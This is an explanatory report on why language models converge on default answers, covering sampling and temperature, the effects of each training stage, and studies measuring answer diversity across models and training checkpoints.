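# Why language models default to single answers, and whether instructions can change them

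## What a default answer is and how a model produces one

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models run assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. They can reply to almost any prompt (the text a user sends), but on many prompts their replies vary far less than they could. A model's default answer is the one it gives most often when other answers would also be valid or when the prompt calls for a different one.

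In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave a large panel of models this prompt: "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." A model replies "oak", which is correct, but so are "birch", "baobab" and hundreds of other answers. The default becomes visible only when someone sends the prompt many times and "oak" keeps coming back.

The other example is an old riddle about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is called Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the day of departure to Monday, which removes the puzzle because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still replies "the horse is called Friday" has produced a pattern-matched answer, meaning one that fits a familiar, similar question but not the one asked.

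This report examines these two kinds of default. In the tree example, many answers are right, and the problem is that the model keeps giving the same one. The riddle has only one right answer, and the familiar answer is a mistake that a reader can spot in a single reply.

### From a prompt to a reply

Models break text into tokens, each of which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Every model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, as the tutorial *The Token Not Taken* explains (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026). The context is all the tokens that come before the next one: the user's prompt, any instructions from the company that built the product, earlier turns of the conversation, and any part of the reply the model has already written.

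The model uses the context to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It condenses the context into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and compares that vector with a stored vector for each token. The more closely the two align, the higher the token's logit. The stored vectors are fixed after training, but the context vector depends on every word of the prompt, so "oak" can score high after one prompt and low after another.

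Logits can be negative and need not sum to 1, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. The software then samples a token, using a random number to choose among the tokens according to their probabilities. That token joins the context, the model computes new logits, and the process repeats until the reply ends. The probability of a three-token answer is the product of its three token probabilities.

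One setting, temperature, acts just before the softmax by dividing every logit. With zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, the probability of token i is

exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after the tree prompt the logit for "oak" stands 2 above the logit for "maple". (The unit for such differences is the nat, from "natural logarithm".) Only the difference matters to the ratio between the two.

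| Temperature | Gap after dividing | "oak" to "maple" | Share of "oak" if these were the only two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | about 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 | 2 | about 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 1 | about 2.7 to 1 | 73% |

Raising the temperature narrows the lead of "oak" but never reverses it. If the gap is wide, the lead may remain large: a gap of 5 nats gives odds of about 148 to 1 at temperature 1 and still about 12 to 1 at temperature 2. A higher temperature also makes bad candidates more likely along with good ones, so someone who wants more kinds of tree also gets more answers that aren't trees. In a toy example by Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-service system has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 cuts the probability of the leading action, looking up the order, from 64% to 45% and raises that of the lowest-scoring one, denying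 the request, from 2% to 8%.

At a temperature of zero the formula would require dividing by zero, so the software takes the most probable token each time. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that this produces repetitive text, so most models sample at a temperature above zero. Many systems also trim the list of tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probability of every other token to zero.

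A model can thus give the same answer a hundred times for either of two reasons. The temperature may be at or near zero, so that the most probable option is chosen however small its lead, which a user can fix by raising the temperature. Or training may have made one answer so probable that the model almost always samples it.

### What each stage of training rewards

Training first adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its logits, to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next at each point in a huge collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model example prompts and answers, and train it to give those answers a high probability. In preference training, people, or a model of their judgements,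 rate one answer above another, and training moves the model towards the higher-rated answers. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes two ways to do this. Developers can fit a separate reward model that predicts people's rankings and use it to score new answers, or they can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and limits how far it moves from its starting point. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The reward may come from a reward model or from a program that checks a sum or runs tests on code. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on post-training, says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RL against a program teaches judgement.

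Not every developer follows that order. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the open model OLMo 2 7B went through SFT, DPO and RL, while Apertus 1.5 8B had RL before DPO and ended with an alignment stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) includes a variant that goes directly from the base model to RL, with no SFT. The team also released the intermediate versions of its models, called checkpoints, so anyone can give a model the same prompt before and after a given stage and see when an answer became dominant.

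The training stages affect the spread of answers differently. In pre-training (the prediction stage) and SFT, the model does best by matching frequencies. If "oak" comes next in three cases out of ten, the ideal probability is 30%. A reward that scores each answer separately sets no such target. If "oak" and "birch" get the same score, a model that always answers "oak" gets as much reward as one that alternates, so the score doesn't push it back towards variety. DPO's limit on how far the model can move from its starting probabilities does push it back to some extent.

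### What an instruction changes

The model's weights don't change while a user types. An instruction is more text in the context, and when it works, it does so by changing the context vector and, through it, the logits. Türkoğlu describes performing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, as in-context learning. The standing instructions that a company writes for its product, usually called a system prompt, also enter the context as tokens, though the user may never see them.

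An instruction is therefore weaker than it looks. Top-k sampling can set a token's probability to zero, but the instruction "do not say oak" cannot, because no part of the system looks up the forbidden word and deletes it. The instruction lowers the logit of "oak" only to the extent that training has produced weights that respond to prohibitions that way, and it also adds the word "oak" to the context. A changed fact in a riddle likewise affects the reply through the context. Through attention, the mechanism by which the computation at one position in the text draws on earlier positions, the word "Monday" can affect the scores for every token of the reply, but so can "cowboy", "rides into town" and "how is that possible", which also appear in the famous version.

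People have tried several sorts of instruction against defaults, and they ask for different things.

A ban is an instruction that rules out a named answer, such as "Name a tree, but not an oak." It is easy to check whether a model complies, but compliance doesn't mean that its answers vary. If every reply is "maple", the model has obeyed the ban but moved to a replacement default, the new single answer it settles on when an instruction rules out the first one.

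A request for variety or randomness, such as "pick a tree at random", doesn't specify an answer. Checking whether it worked takes a large set of replies, because a single reply of "oak" could still be a random pick.

In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers in one reply with a probability for each, such as five trees and how likely each should be, and can then use ordinary software to draw one from the list. The reply contains the spread of answers as text, so the spread doesn't have to exist in the logits. The trees already listed are in the context when the model computes the scores for the next one, so it can avoid repeats, which it can't do when it gives single answers separately. The stated probabilities may still be inaccurate.

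Finally, a prompt can state a changed condition without mentioning any answer. It gives the fact that makes the familiar answer wrong (the cowboy leaves on Monday), and the model has to work out the right one. A user may also warn that the puzzle differs from the well-known version. This is closer to banning the familiar answer, but it still does not reveal the right answer.

### Separate calls share no memory

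A program that uses a commercial model sends it a request, or call, and gets a reply. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a page of its developer documentation, describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise tells developers to send the full conversation history every time. In OpenAI's example, a program asks for a joke and then for another. The second request makes sense only because the program includes the first joke in the input. Both companies can also store a conversation so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but earlier turns still affect the reply only if they are in the context.

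Experimenters use separate conversations to collect first replies. Parikh started a new conversation for every prompt, and Fascendini and colleagues sent each riddle in its own call. After ninety-nine such calls, the model may have answered "oak" every time, but the hundredth call's context contains no record of this, so an instruction to "give a different answer each time" has nothing to refer to. A person asked for a tree a hundred times would start to vary their answers, if only out of boredom. With separate calls, all the variety has to come from the probabilities within each call.

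Within one conversation, however, when a user writes "now name another tree", the model's input also includes the trees it has already named. A user who gets ten different trees in one chat has therefore learned little about what ten users would get in separate chats.

### Measuring a default

The simplest measure is the modal share, which is the fraction of answers in a set that match the most frequent answer, or mode. If ten calls return seven oaks, two maples and a birch, the modal share is 0.7. The figure means little without the temperature, since almost any model will score close to 1 at temperature zero.

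Surprisal measures how rare an answer is. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the answer's probability, in bits, so an answer with probability 1/2 scores 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 scores 3. Parikh estimates the probability from the pooled answers of all the other models to the same prompt, adding 1 to every count so that an answer no other model gave gets a high but finite score. Suppose the other models gave 96 answers, 79 of them "oak", and the model under test replies once with "oak" and once with "baobab", which no other model gave. If there are four different trees in all, including baobab, adding 1 for each raises the total count from 96 to 100. "Oak" then has a probability of 80/100 and a surprisal of 0.32 bits, "baobab" has a probability of 1/100 and a surprisal of 6.64 bits, and the model's average is about 3.5 bits.

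A high modal share does not imply a low surprisal. A model that replied "baobab" to every call would be as rigid as possible, with a modal share of 1, but its surprisal would be very high.

Some prompts set target probabilities for the model's answers, such as a request for heads 70% of the time and tails 30%. The total variation distance (TV) between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A model that replies "heads" on every call differs from the 70/30 target by 0.30 on heads and 0.30 on tails, so its TV is 0.30. A model that always replies "7" when asked for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 10 has a TV of 0.90. Always giving the same answer therefore misses the target by much more when the target is spread evenly over ten numbers than when it already favours heads.

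For the riddle with the changed day, the relevant measures are the fraction of replies that are correct and how many of the wrong ones give the answer to the famous version. Spread is not relevant here.

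## One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh gave the tree prompt and 95 others to 105 models from more than twenty developers. Almost all the prompts ask for a member of a category (a tool, a cheese, a philosopher, a vice), and one is just "Pick a word." Every prompt ends with an instruction to reply in one word. Each model got each prompt eight times, in separate conversations with no system prompt, at a requested temperature of 1. The results below come from the October 2026 version, which has 78,348 usable answers.

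A program puts each reply in lower case, strips the punctuation and keeps the last word, so "A common color is blue." counts as "blue". It also merges plurals with singulars and combines spelling variants from a reviewed list. Two answers match only if the resulting words are the same, and the program doesn't judge whether different words have similar meanings.

Each answer then gets its surprisal against the other models' answers, for which the full formula is:

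surprisal = −log₂ [ (n + 1) ÷ (N + V) ]

Here n is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of different answers to the prompt, including those of the model under test. An answer with a 95% share scores about 0.07 bits (−log₂ 0.95), and the added ones raise that only slightly. The 104 other models supply up to 832 answers, so if the answers include ten different trees, a tree that no other model named scores about 9.7 bits. A model's overall score is the mean over all its answers to the prompts.

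### Which answers win

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer accounts for at least 80% of the panel's responses. In the median category, the top answer accounts for 58%.

| Prompt | Most common answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name a desert | Sahara | 99% |
| Name a constellation | Orion | 97% |
| Name a tree | oak | 95% |
| Name a tool | hammer | 95% |
| Name a vegetable | carrot | 92% |
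| Name a painter | Picasso | 59% |
| Pick a word | serendipity | 46% |
| Name a gemstone | diamond | 30% |
| Name a virtue | honesty | 23% |

"Pick a word" gave the oddest result, because the prompt allows any English word, yet 372 of 816 answers were "serendipity". The next most common were "apple" (44) and "ephemeral" (30), and the panel produced 122 different words in total.

The winning answer is usually not the word models would have met most often in training. Parikh checked the answers against a list of word frequencies compiled from several large collections of text, and the winner was the most frequent word among the answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it took only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. "Serendipity" ranks 113th by frequency among the 122 words the panel picked. A program that chose among the same answers in proportion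 to their frequency would give the winning answer an average share of 12%, whereas the models gave it 63%. Within a category, more common words do tend to collect more answers (the average rank correlation is 0.30). Frequency therefore helps determine which answers appear at all, but something else determines the winner. Replies alone can't show what that is, though Parikh also ran the census on saved checkpoints of open models and found that the largest shift towards the panel's answers came at SFT.

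The one-word limit doesn't explain the agreement either, at least for ordinary categories. When Parikh removed it and counted the first definite answer in each longer reply, "oak" still led with 95%. Names of people are the exception. Without the limit, the panel's top answer changes from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh, whose name doesn't fit in one word. Small or eccentric models don't explain the agreement, since the 87 models from the major US, Chinese and enterprise labs agree slightly more than the full panel does. Among those 87, 31 categories reach 80% agreement and "serendipity" gets 49%.

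When models don't give the top answer, they mostly agree on the second one. "Mustard" makes up 91% of the condiment answers that aren't "ketchup", Tesla 95% of the inventor answers that aren't Edison, and "mango" 77% of the fruit answers that aren't "apple". These runs didn't test instructions that rule out the first answer, but they suggest that a model forbidden to say "ketchup" would probably default to another single answer.

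### How far models and releases differ

Scores run from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's small open model Phi-4. The next highest is Hermes 4 70B at 3.68. Each extra bit means that a model's answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models, so Claude Opus 4.5's answers are about six times as likely as Hermes 4 70B's. Models tuned to play personas or retrained by communities average 2.50 bits, and small open models average 2.33. Assistants from the big US labs average 1.54, and those from Chinese labs average 1.59. Twenty-seven models gave no unique answers.

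A high score doesn't always mean useful variety. Nearly a third of Phi-4's answers came from no other model. Parikh checked 22 of these by hand and found that 15 were valid, such as "pectolite" for a mineral. Most of the other seven, such as "barometer" for a type of weather, didn't belong to the category.

A model can also score high in two ways. Claude Fable 5 replied "gouda" to the cheese prompt and "mango" to the fruit prompt eight times out of eight. Its defaults are as fixed as other models' but less common. WizardLM-2 scores 3.04 bits because its answers vary from call to call. To distinguish the two, Parikh repeated the whole census at a requested temperature of zero. WizardLM-2 fell to 0.94 bits, the lowest score on the panel, so its most probable answers are ordinary. Fable 5 still scored higher than the more conventional Claude Sonnet 5.

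In that re-run, only 58 of the 105 routes to a model obeyed the temperature setting. The other 47, including those to every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards, returned the same spread of answers as before. Users therefore can't find out how much of the remaining variety in these models comes from sampling by turning the temperature down. Parikh's scores describe each model together with whatever settings its provider applies.

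Have models become more conventional over time? Parikh followed 58 models from six families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek) in order of release. Overall, surprisal falls with later releases, but weakly (a correlation of −0.27). Once small and flagship models are kept apart, the correlation shrinks to −0.12, which chance could easily produce. The families behave differently:

- GPT went from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen also became more conventional.
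- Claude fell from 2.29 (Claude 3 Haiku) to 1.00 (Opus 4.5), and then partly turned back: Fable 5 scores 1.76 and Sonnet 5.5 scores 1.98, although Opus 5.5 is at 1.35.
- DeepSeek has no steady direction. Its v3-0324 scores 1.61, v3.2 scores 3.23, and the two v4 models are back below 1.9.

DeepSeek v3.2 descends from the same base model as v3-0324, with further training and a new RL recipe on top, so whatever doubled the score happened after the base model was finished. The jump came in one release and was largely gone by v4, so a high or low score needn't be a lasting trait of a model family.

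Many recent models can "reason", which means that they write out their working before the reply. This made their answers more conventional, although one might expect a model that considers several trees to choose a less obvious one. Parikh compared 25 models that let the user switch reasoning off. They averaged 1.54 bits with their default settings and 2.10 with reasoning off, and the difference went in that direction for 22 of the 25. The working may mention the typical answer, which is then in the context when the model writes its reply, but the census did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, part of the conformity of current assistants comes from a default setting that a provider or developer could change.

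### The comparison with people

People also converge on common answers, but usually less than the models do. For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the panel with published responses that Van Overschelde and colleagues collected from American undergraduates around 2004. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first responses. The models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. When asked for a tree, 95% of the models answered "oak", compared with 31% of people who gave it as their first response.

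People's second most common answers are nearly absent from the models' replies. "Orange" was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but it appeared only 3 times in 828 model answers. "Tomato" was the first vegetable named by 11% of people and made up 0.2% of the models' answers. Models may have reason to leave it out, since tomatoes are botanically fruits.

The gap is large, but the comparison is loose. The students listed as many members of a category as they could, and Parikh took the first item on each list, whereas the models were asked for one word. The students also came from one country at one time, and a broader population would probably give more varied answers, which would widen the gap. On the other hand, the 20 categories lean towards ones with an obvious leading example, since the models' average there is 69%, against a median of 58% over all 96. Wording also makes a large difference,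 as the models answer "diamond" 30% of the time when asked to "Name a gemstone" but 88% of the time when asked for "a precious stone", the phrase in the student study. For six categories with such differences, Parikh used the students' wording on a smaller panel of 44 models.

The comparison also counts each student once but each model eight times. Models still agree more than people when each model gets a single vote, for its most frequent answer. On the 14 categories with complete human data, the top answer then takes 75% of the votes for models and 34% for people. The effective number of answers, meaning how many equally common answers would be as spread out as the real ones, is 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

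"Country" is one of the two categories where people gave more uniform answers than the models, and it shows how much a default depends on who is answering. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived, while the models named it in two of 820 answers. The rest of the models' answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and other countries.

### Asking for an unusual fruit

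A user who wants a less obvious answer than "apple" can ask for one. Parikh tried this with the prompt "Name an unusual fruit" on the 44 models in an earlier version of the census. The models gave 12 different answers, compared with 4 for the plain fruit prompt.

The instruction tripled the number of different fruits, but that count gives a fruit that one model named once the same weight as a fruit that dozens of models named. Most of the answers were "durian" (44%) or "rambutan" (34%). The three most common fruits made up 84% of the answers, and the other nine made up the remaining 16%.

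This is a replacement default, because the word "unusual" rules out "apple" without naming it and the answers settle on the standard examples of an unusual fruit. The extra word changes the logits, but nothing in the request makes them flatter. "Unusual fruit" behaves like another category with its own favourite answer, just as "a precious stone" has a stronger favourite than "a gemstone".

The shares pool all 44 models, so the shift from one dominant fruit to two leading ones could mean either that each model switches between "durian" and "rambutan" or that some models always answer "durian" and others always answer "rambutan". Individual users get a little variety if each model switches, but otherwise each model is as rigid as it was with "apple". In both cases, the replacement depends on how the request excludes the first answer. Models that give another fruit without being asked to avoid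 "apple" mostly answer "mango", which is evidently not the usual answer when the request is for an "unusual" fruit.

### Asking for JSON

An instruction can change the answer without mentioning variety or the subject of the question. Software that calls a model usually asks for the reply in a fixed format that a program can read, most commonly JSON, which labels each piece of data. For a companion study, *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) sent 31 of the census prompts to 44 models, but asked for a JSON record with a single field labelled "word" instead of asking for one word.

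The answers became more alike. "Serendipity" rose from 41% to 64% of the replies to "Pick a word", and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Average surprisal, with JSON answers scored only against other JSON answers, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. In 28 of the 31 categories, the most common answer stayed the same and usually became more common. It changed only where the earlier favourite had been weak. Among insects, for example, "butterfly" replaced "ant".

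Theshift varied a good deal between models. Only six of the 44 shifted by enough to rule out noise individually, all of them towards the common answers. DeepSeek v3.2's surprisal fell by half, from 2.63 bits to 1.32, while models whose answers were already conventional hardly changed.

Surprisal is a noisy measure for a single model, so Parikh also looked at which answers each model repeated. The four runs per prompt produced 144 cases in which a model kept giving an answer other than the panel's favourite, such as Fable 5's "gouda". Parikh sampled each case again, 20 times with the plain prompt and 20 times with the JSON request. In 76 of the 144, the distribution of answers shifted by more than chance would explain, and Parikh puts the share that reverted outright to the panel's favourite at 29%. Some models settled on a new answer instead. Fable 5 never named "cerulean" as a colour in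 plain chat but named it every time in JSON. GPT-5.6 Terra and Fable 5 both answered "mango" in all 20 plain-chat runs. Under JSON, Terra answered "apple" every time, while Fable 5 still answered "mango" in 19 runs.

Two controls narrow down the cause. The first tested the effect of forcing a reply into a format by blocking every token that would break it, which some services can do. Parikh's main runs used no such blocking, and adding it on the 36 models whose providers support it lowered average surprisal by only another 0.03 bits, so nearly all of the effect comes from the request itself. The second control compared JSON with other formats. XML, which models also often have to produce for software, had about the same effect. YAML and CSV, which are data formats too, had no reliable effect over the whole set of prompts, and asking for the answer in square brackets made the answers slightly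 more varied. Parikh takes this as a sign that training models to use software tools has tied JSON and XML to conventional answers. That is plausible, but each format had only one wording, and on "Pick a word" YAML increased "serendipity" answers as much as JSON did, which training on tools doesn't obviously explain.

People try models out in a chat window, then build products that call them through JSON, where the defaults may be different and narrower. This matters for a program that asks a model for survey answers or gift ideas, but not when a field has one correct value, such as a date copied from an invoice.

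### Longer texts and the trouble with similarity scores

Exact matching shows whether two models gave the same answer without needing a threshold or a second model as judge. But it only works for one-word replies, in this case in English, so it can't measure tone, structure, the ideas in an essay or the course of a conversation. Parikh's pilot runs suggest how looser methods can mislead. Measured by the similarity of its free-form replies, ERNIE 4.5 looked like the most original model on the panel because its replies were long-winded and heavily formatted. When limited to one word, it scored 1.38 bits, which put it in the more conventional half.

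The best-known claim about longer texts comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests that real users had sent to chatbots, collected 50 replies to each from every model, and reported on 25 models in detail. They compared replies using an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector. The similarity score for two replies is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

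Jiang and colleagues' main example was a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of 1,250 replies, they saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object mainly to the baseline. Any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a rough length, whoever writes them. A similarity of 0.8 looks extreme only because it is compared with the score for replies to two unrelated requests, typically about 0.11. The fairer comparison is between replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the original replies by idea in two ways, by grouping the vectors and by having a language model label the texts. Pairs with different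 ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8.

So a score above 0.8 doesn't show that two replies make the same point. This objection doesn't refute the finding, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim it does. Some of the convergence remains under the stricter test. In the original study, about 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even under a sampling rule meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

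The disagreement about the metaphors is narrower than it sounds. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new ones from 15 more recent models and used a model to note what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and in 90.2% of 2,150 of Jiang and colleagues' own replies, which came from 43 models. But the description of two clusters is wrong, because weaving accounts for only 3.3% of the original replies and the rest are a wide mix of rare images. Jiang and colleagues' wording also varies between versions of their paper. Schaeffer and colleagues quote "just two primary clusters", while another version describes two visually prominent regions in the plot and warns that unrelated replies aren't a matched baseline. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. For the question of defaults, the share of rivers is more useful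 than any similarity score, because it is the modal share applied to ideas.

The student records give at least a rough human comparison for one-word answers, but nobody has yet compared the models' metaphors with people's. "Time is a river" is among the oldest metaphors, and human writers might rely on it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies to three prompts but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

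Schaeffer and colleagues also tested five rewordings of the request. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, and another told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. The replies spread out in embedding space under all five. Among replies that could be labelled with a clear idea, the share expressing the most common one fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and up to 45% of the replies were too hard to classify, compared with 20% before. It's therefore unclear whether the rewordings produced new ideas or only more elaborate phrasing. The study also didn't check whether the new metaphors were any good.

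Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked about facts instead of style or imagery. They put 200 differently worded requests for information on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, to 27 models. Another model split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The measure of variety is

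exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. This is an effective number once more. Four equally common claims score 4, while four claims with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score about 2.6. Before comparing models, Wright and colleagues cut the samples down so that each covered its range of claims equally well.

Every model scored below a web search, defined here as the text of up to 40 top Google results for the topic. Search averaged 3,110 and the best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, so search was 18.7% more varied. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than search, when the correct figure is 15.7%. Wright and colleagues regard the gap as a minimum because their search sample was small. Giving the models passages from search results raised their variety considerably.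 Smaller models were more varied than large ones.

Wright and colleagues also found that newer models make more varied claims than older ones in every family they tested except Qwen, with one of the largest gains in GPT-5. In Parikh's census, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, which appear in both studies, become steadily more conventional, at 2.06, 1.63 and 1.47 bits. The results are compatible because the studies measure different things. Parikh repeats one short prompt and records the first choice, while Wright and colleagues vary the request 200 ways and count all the claims in the replies. A newer model can mention more facts about the Berlin Wall across 200 requests and still answer "oak" whenever someone asks it for a tree.

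## When in training the single answer appears

The census shows that "oak" and "serendipity" are the most common answers, but a finished model's replies can't show when in training they became so. With closed models such as Claude and GPT, outsiders can test only the version on sale. The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints for its OLMo and Tülu models, so anyone can compare the base model with the versions produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning (RL). If the share of "oak" doubles between two of these checkpoints under the same prompt and settings, the training between them caused the increase.

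Each training stage starts from the result of the one before, so comparing checkpoints shows what DPO does to a model that has already had SFT, not what it would do alone. The base model also complicates the comparison because it only continues text. After "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." it may write another instruction or a paragraph about gardening. Researchers can count such output as is or try a different prompt to get an answer, and their choice affects how large the change from base to SFT looks.

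### The census at each stage

Parikh ran the 96 one-word prompts 20 times each on every training stage of three open models and scored the answers against those of the 105 models in the census. The table lists the average surprisal in bits, followed by the percentage of answers that match the panel's most common one. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
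|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 (23%) | 2.44 (54%) | 2.18 (58%) | 2.15 (57%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 (25%) | 3.74 (37%) | 3.36 (43%) | 3.26 (42%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 (5%) | 5.62 (22%) | 5.75 (19%) | 5.92 (18%) |

SFT accounts for 92% of the total fall in surprisal in the larger OLMo model and 81% in the smaller one. In Tülu, unlike the OLMo models, DPO and RL then move answers slightly away from the panel's. Only the base and final versions of a fourth model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, were available, and surprisal fell from 6.81 to 3.57 bits between them.

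The checkpoints' own answers also became less varied. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the average spread was equivalent to about nine equally common answers per prompt at the base stage, two and a half after SFT, and about two after RL.

Parikh let the base models write raw continuations, which inflates their surprisal, so part of the big first step is the model learning to answer the question. A second test avoids this problem by reading the probabilities directly. Parikh took the panel's top answers in each category, about six of them, and checked which one each checkpoint gave the highest probability. For the OLMo 3.1 32B base model, this was the panel's favourite in 68% of the categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. The other base models scored between 56% and 68%. SFT didn't raise the OLMo model's 68%, but it raised the favourite's share of the candidates' combined probability from 44% to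 58%.

That is a much smaller change than the jump from 23% to 54% in the sampled answers. The difference comes from the other things the base model wrote, including rare answers and text that wasn't an answer. For most categories, then, SFT got this model to name a tree and somewhat widened the lead "oak" already had, rather than teaching it that "oak" is the tree to name.

The pattern for "serendipity" looks different. When asked 200 times to pick a word, the OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave it in 199 usable answers. After SFT it was the top answer, with 27 of 198 (14%), and it then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after RL. The word could still have had a small probability in the base model, since a word with a probability of 1% would be missing from 199 answers about one time in seven. Even from 1%, though, the rise to 14% is large. The smaller models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu, gave the word 0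 times in 50 at every stage.

Parikh searched OLMo's SFT data for "serendipity" and found it in 395 of 2.15 million examples. Some of those examples are invented transcripts of a model using software tools, including one that returns a random word, most often "serendipity" (21 times). A language model wrote these transcripts, so one model's default may have entered another's training data. Parikh presents this as a correlation, and nobody has reported testing it by retraining the model without those examples. Since the finished OLMo model says "serendipity" only 2% of the time, its training history can't by itself explain why the panel says it 46% of the time.

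### Checkpoints that must follow stated probabilities

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told each model what probabilities its answers should have, called it 200 times, and measured the total variation distance (TV) between the requested distribution and the results, rather than comparing models with each other. They used five targets: the numbers 1 to 5 with equal probability, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, and two uneven distributions over five options. A model that always gave the most likely answer would have an average TV of 0.54 across these targets.

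They first compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, meaning the ones that have been through post-training.

| Model | Base, mean TV | Instruction-tuned, mean TV |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned Qwen model's score was exactly what repeating a single answer would produce. Mistral's developer describes its post-training as SFT alone, so the damage can occur without RL or preference training. The base models also did poorly, with all three missing both uneven five-way targets by 0.30 or more. Tuning helped in one case, reducing Llama's distance on the 70/30 choice from 0.15 to 0.02.

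Next, Jang and colleagues ran the test on each stage of OLMo 2 7B. The mean TV was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RL. To check whether any long stretch of extra training would also raise TV, they tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen2.5 base model trained to predict trillions more tokens of text, without instruction examples. Its TV was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. So more training narrows the answers only if it is of a particular kind.

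These comparisons still have the base-model problem, because Jang and colleagues showed the base models three worked examples before each question but gave the tuned models only the question, in their usual chat format. Either the weights or the prompt could have caused the difference. Their last experiment removes the prompt as an explanation.

The researchers first subtracted each of the base model's weights from the matching weight in the tuned model. These differences make up the tuning update, which is everything that post-training changed. The researchers then multiplied all the differences by the same factor and added the results to the base model's weights. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.58 in the tuned one, a factor of 0.25 gives 0.52. A factor of 0 gives the base model and a factor of 1 gives the tuned model, while 1.25 gives 0.60, which is further from the base than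 the released model. The researchers gave every version the same prompt with the same three worked examples, and measured its TV and, at temperature zero, the probability of its top answer.

| Fraction of the update | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (base to SFT), TV | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| OLMo 2, probability of top answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
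| Qwen2.5 (base to tuned), TV | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5, probability of top answer | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

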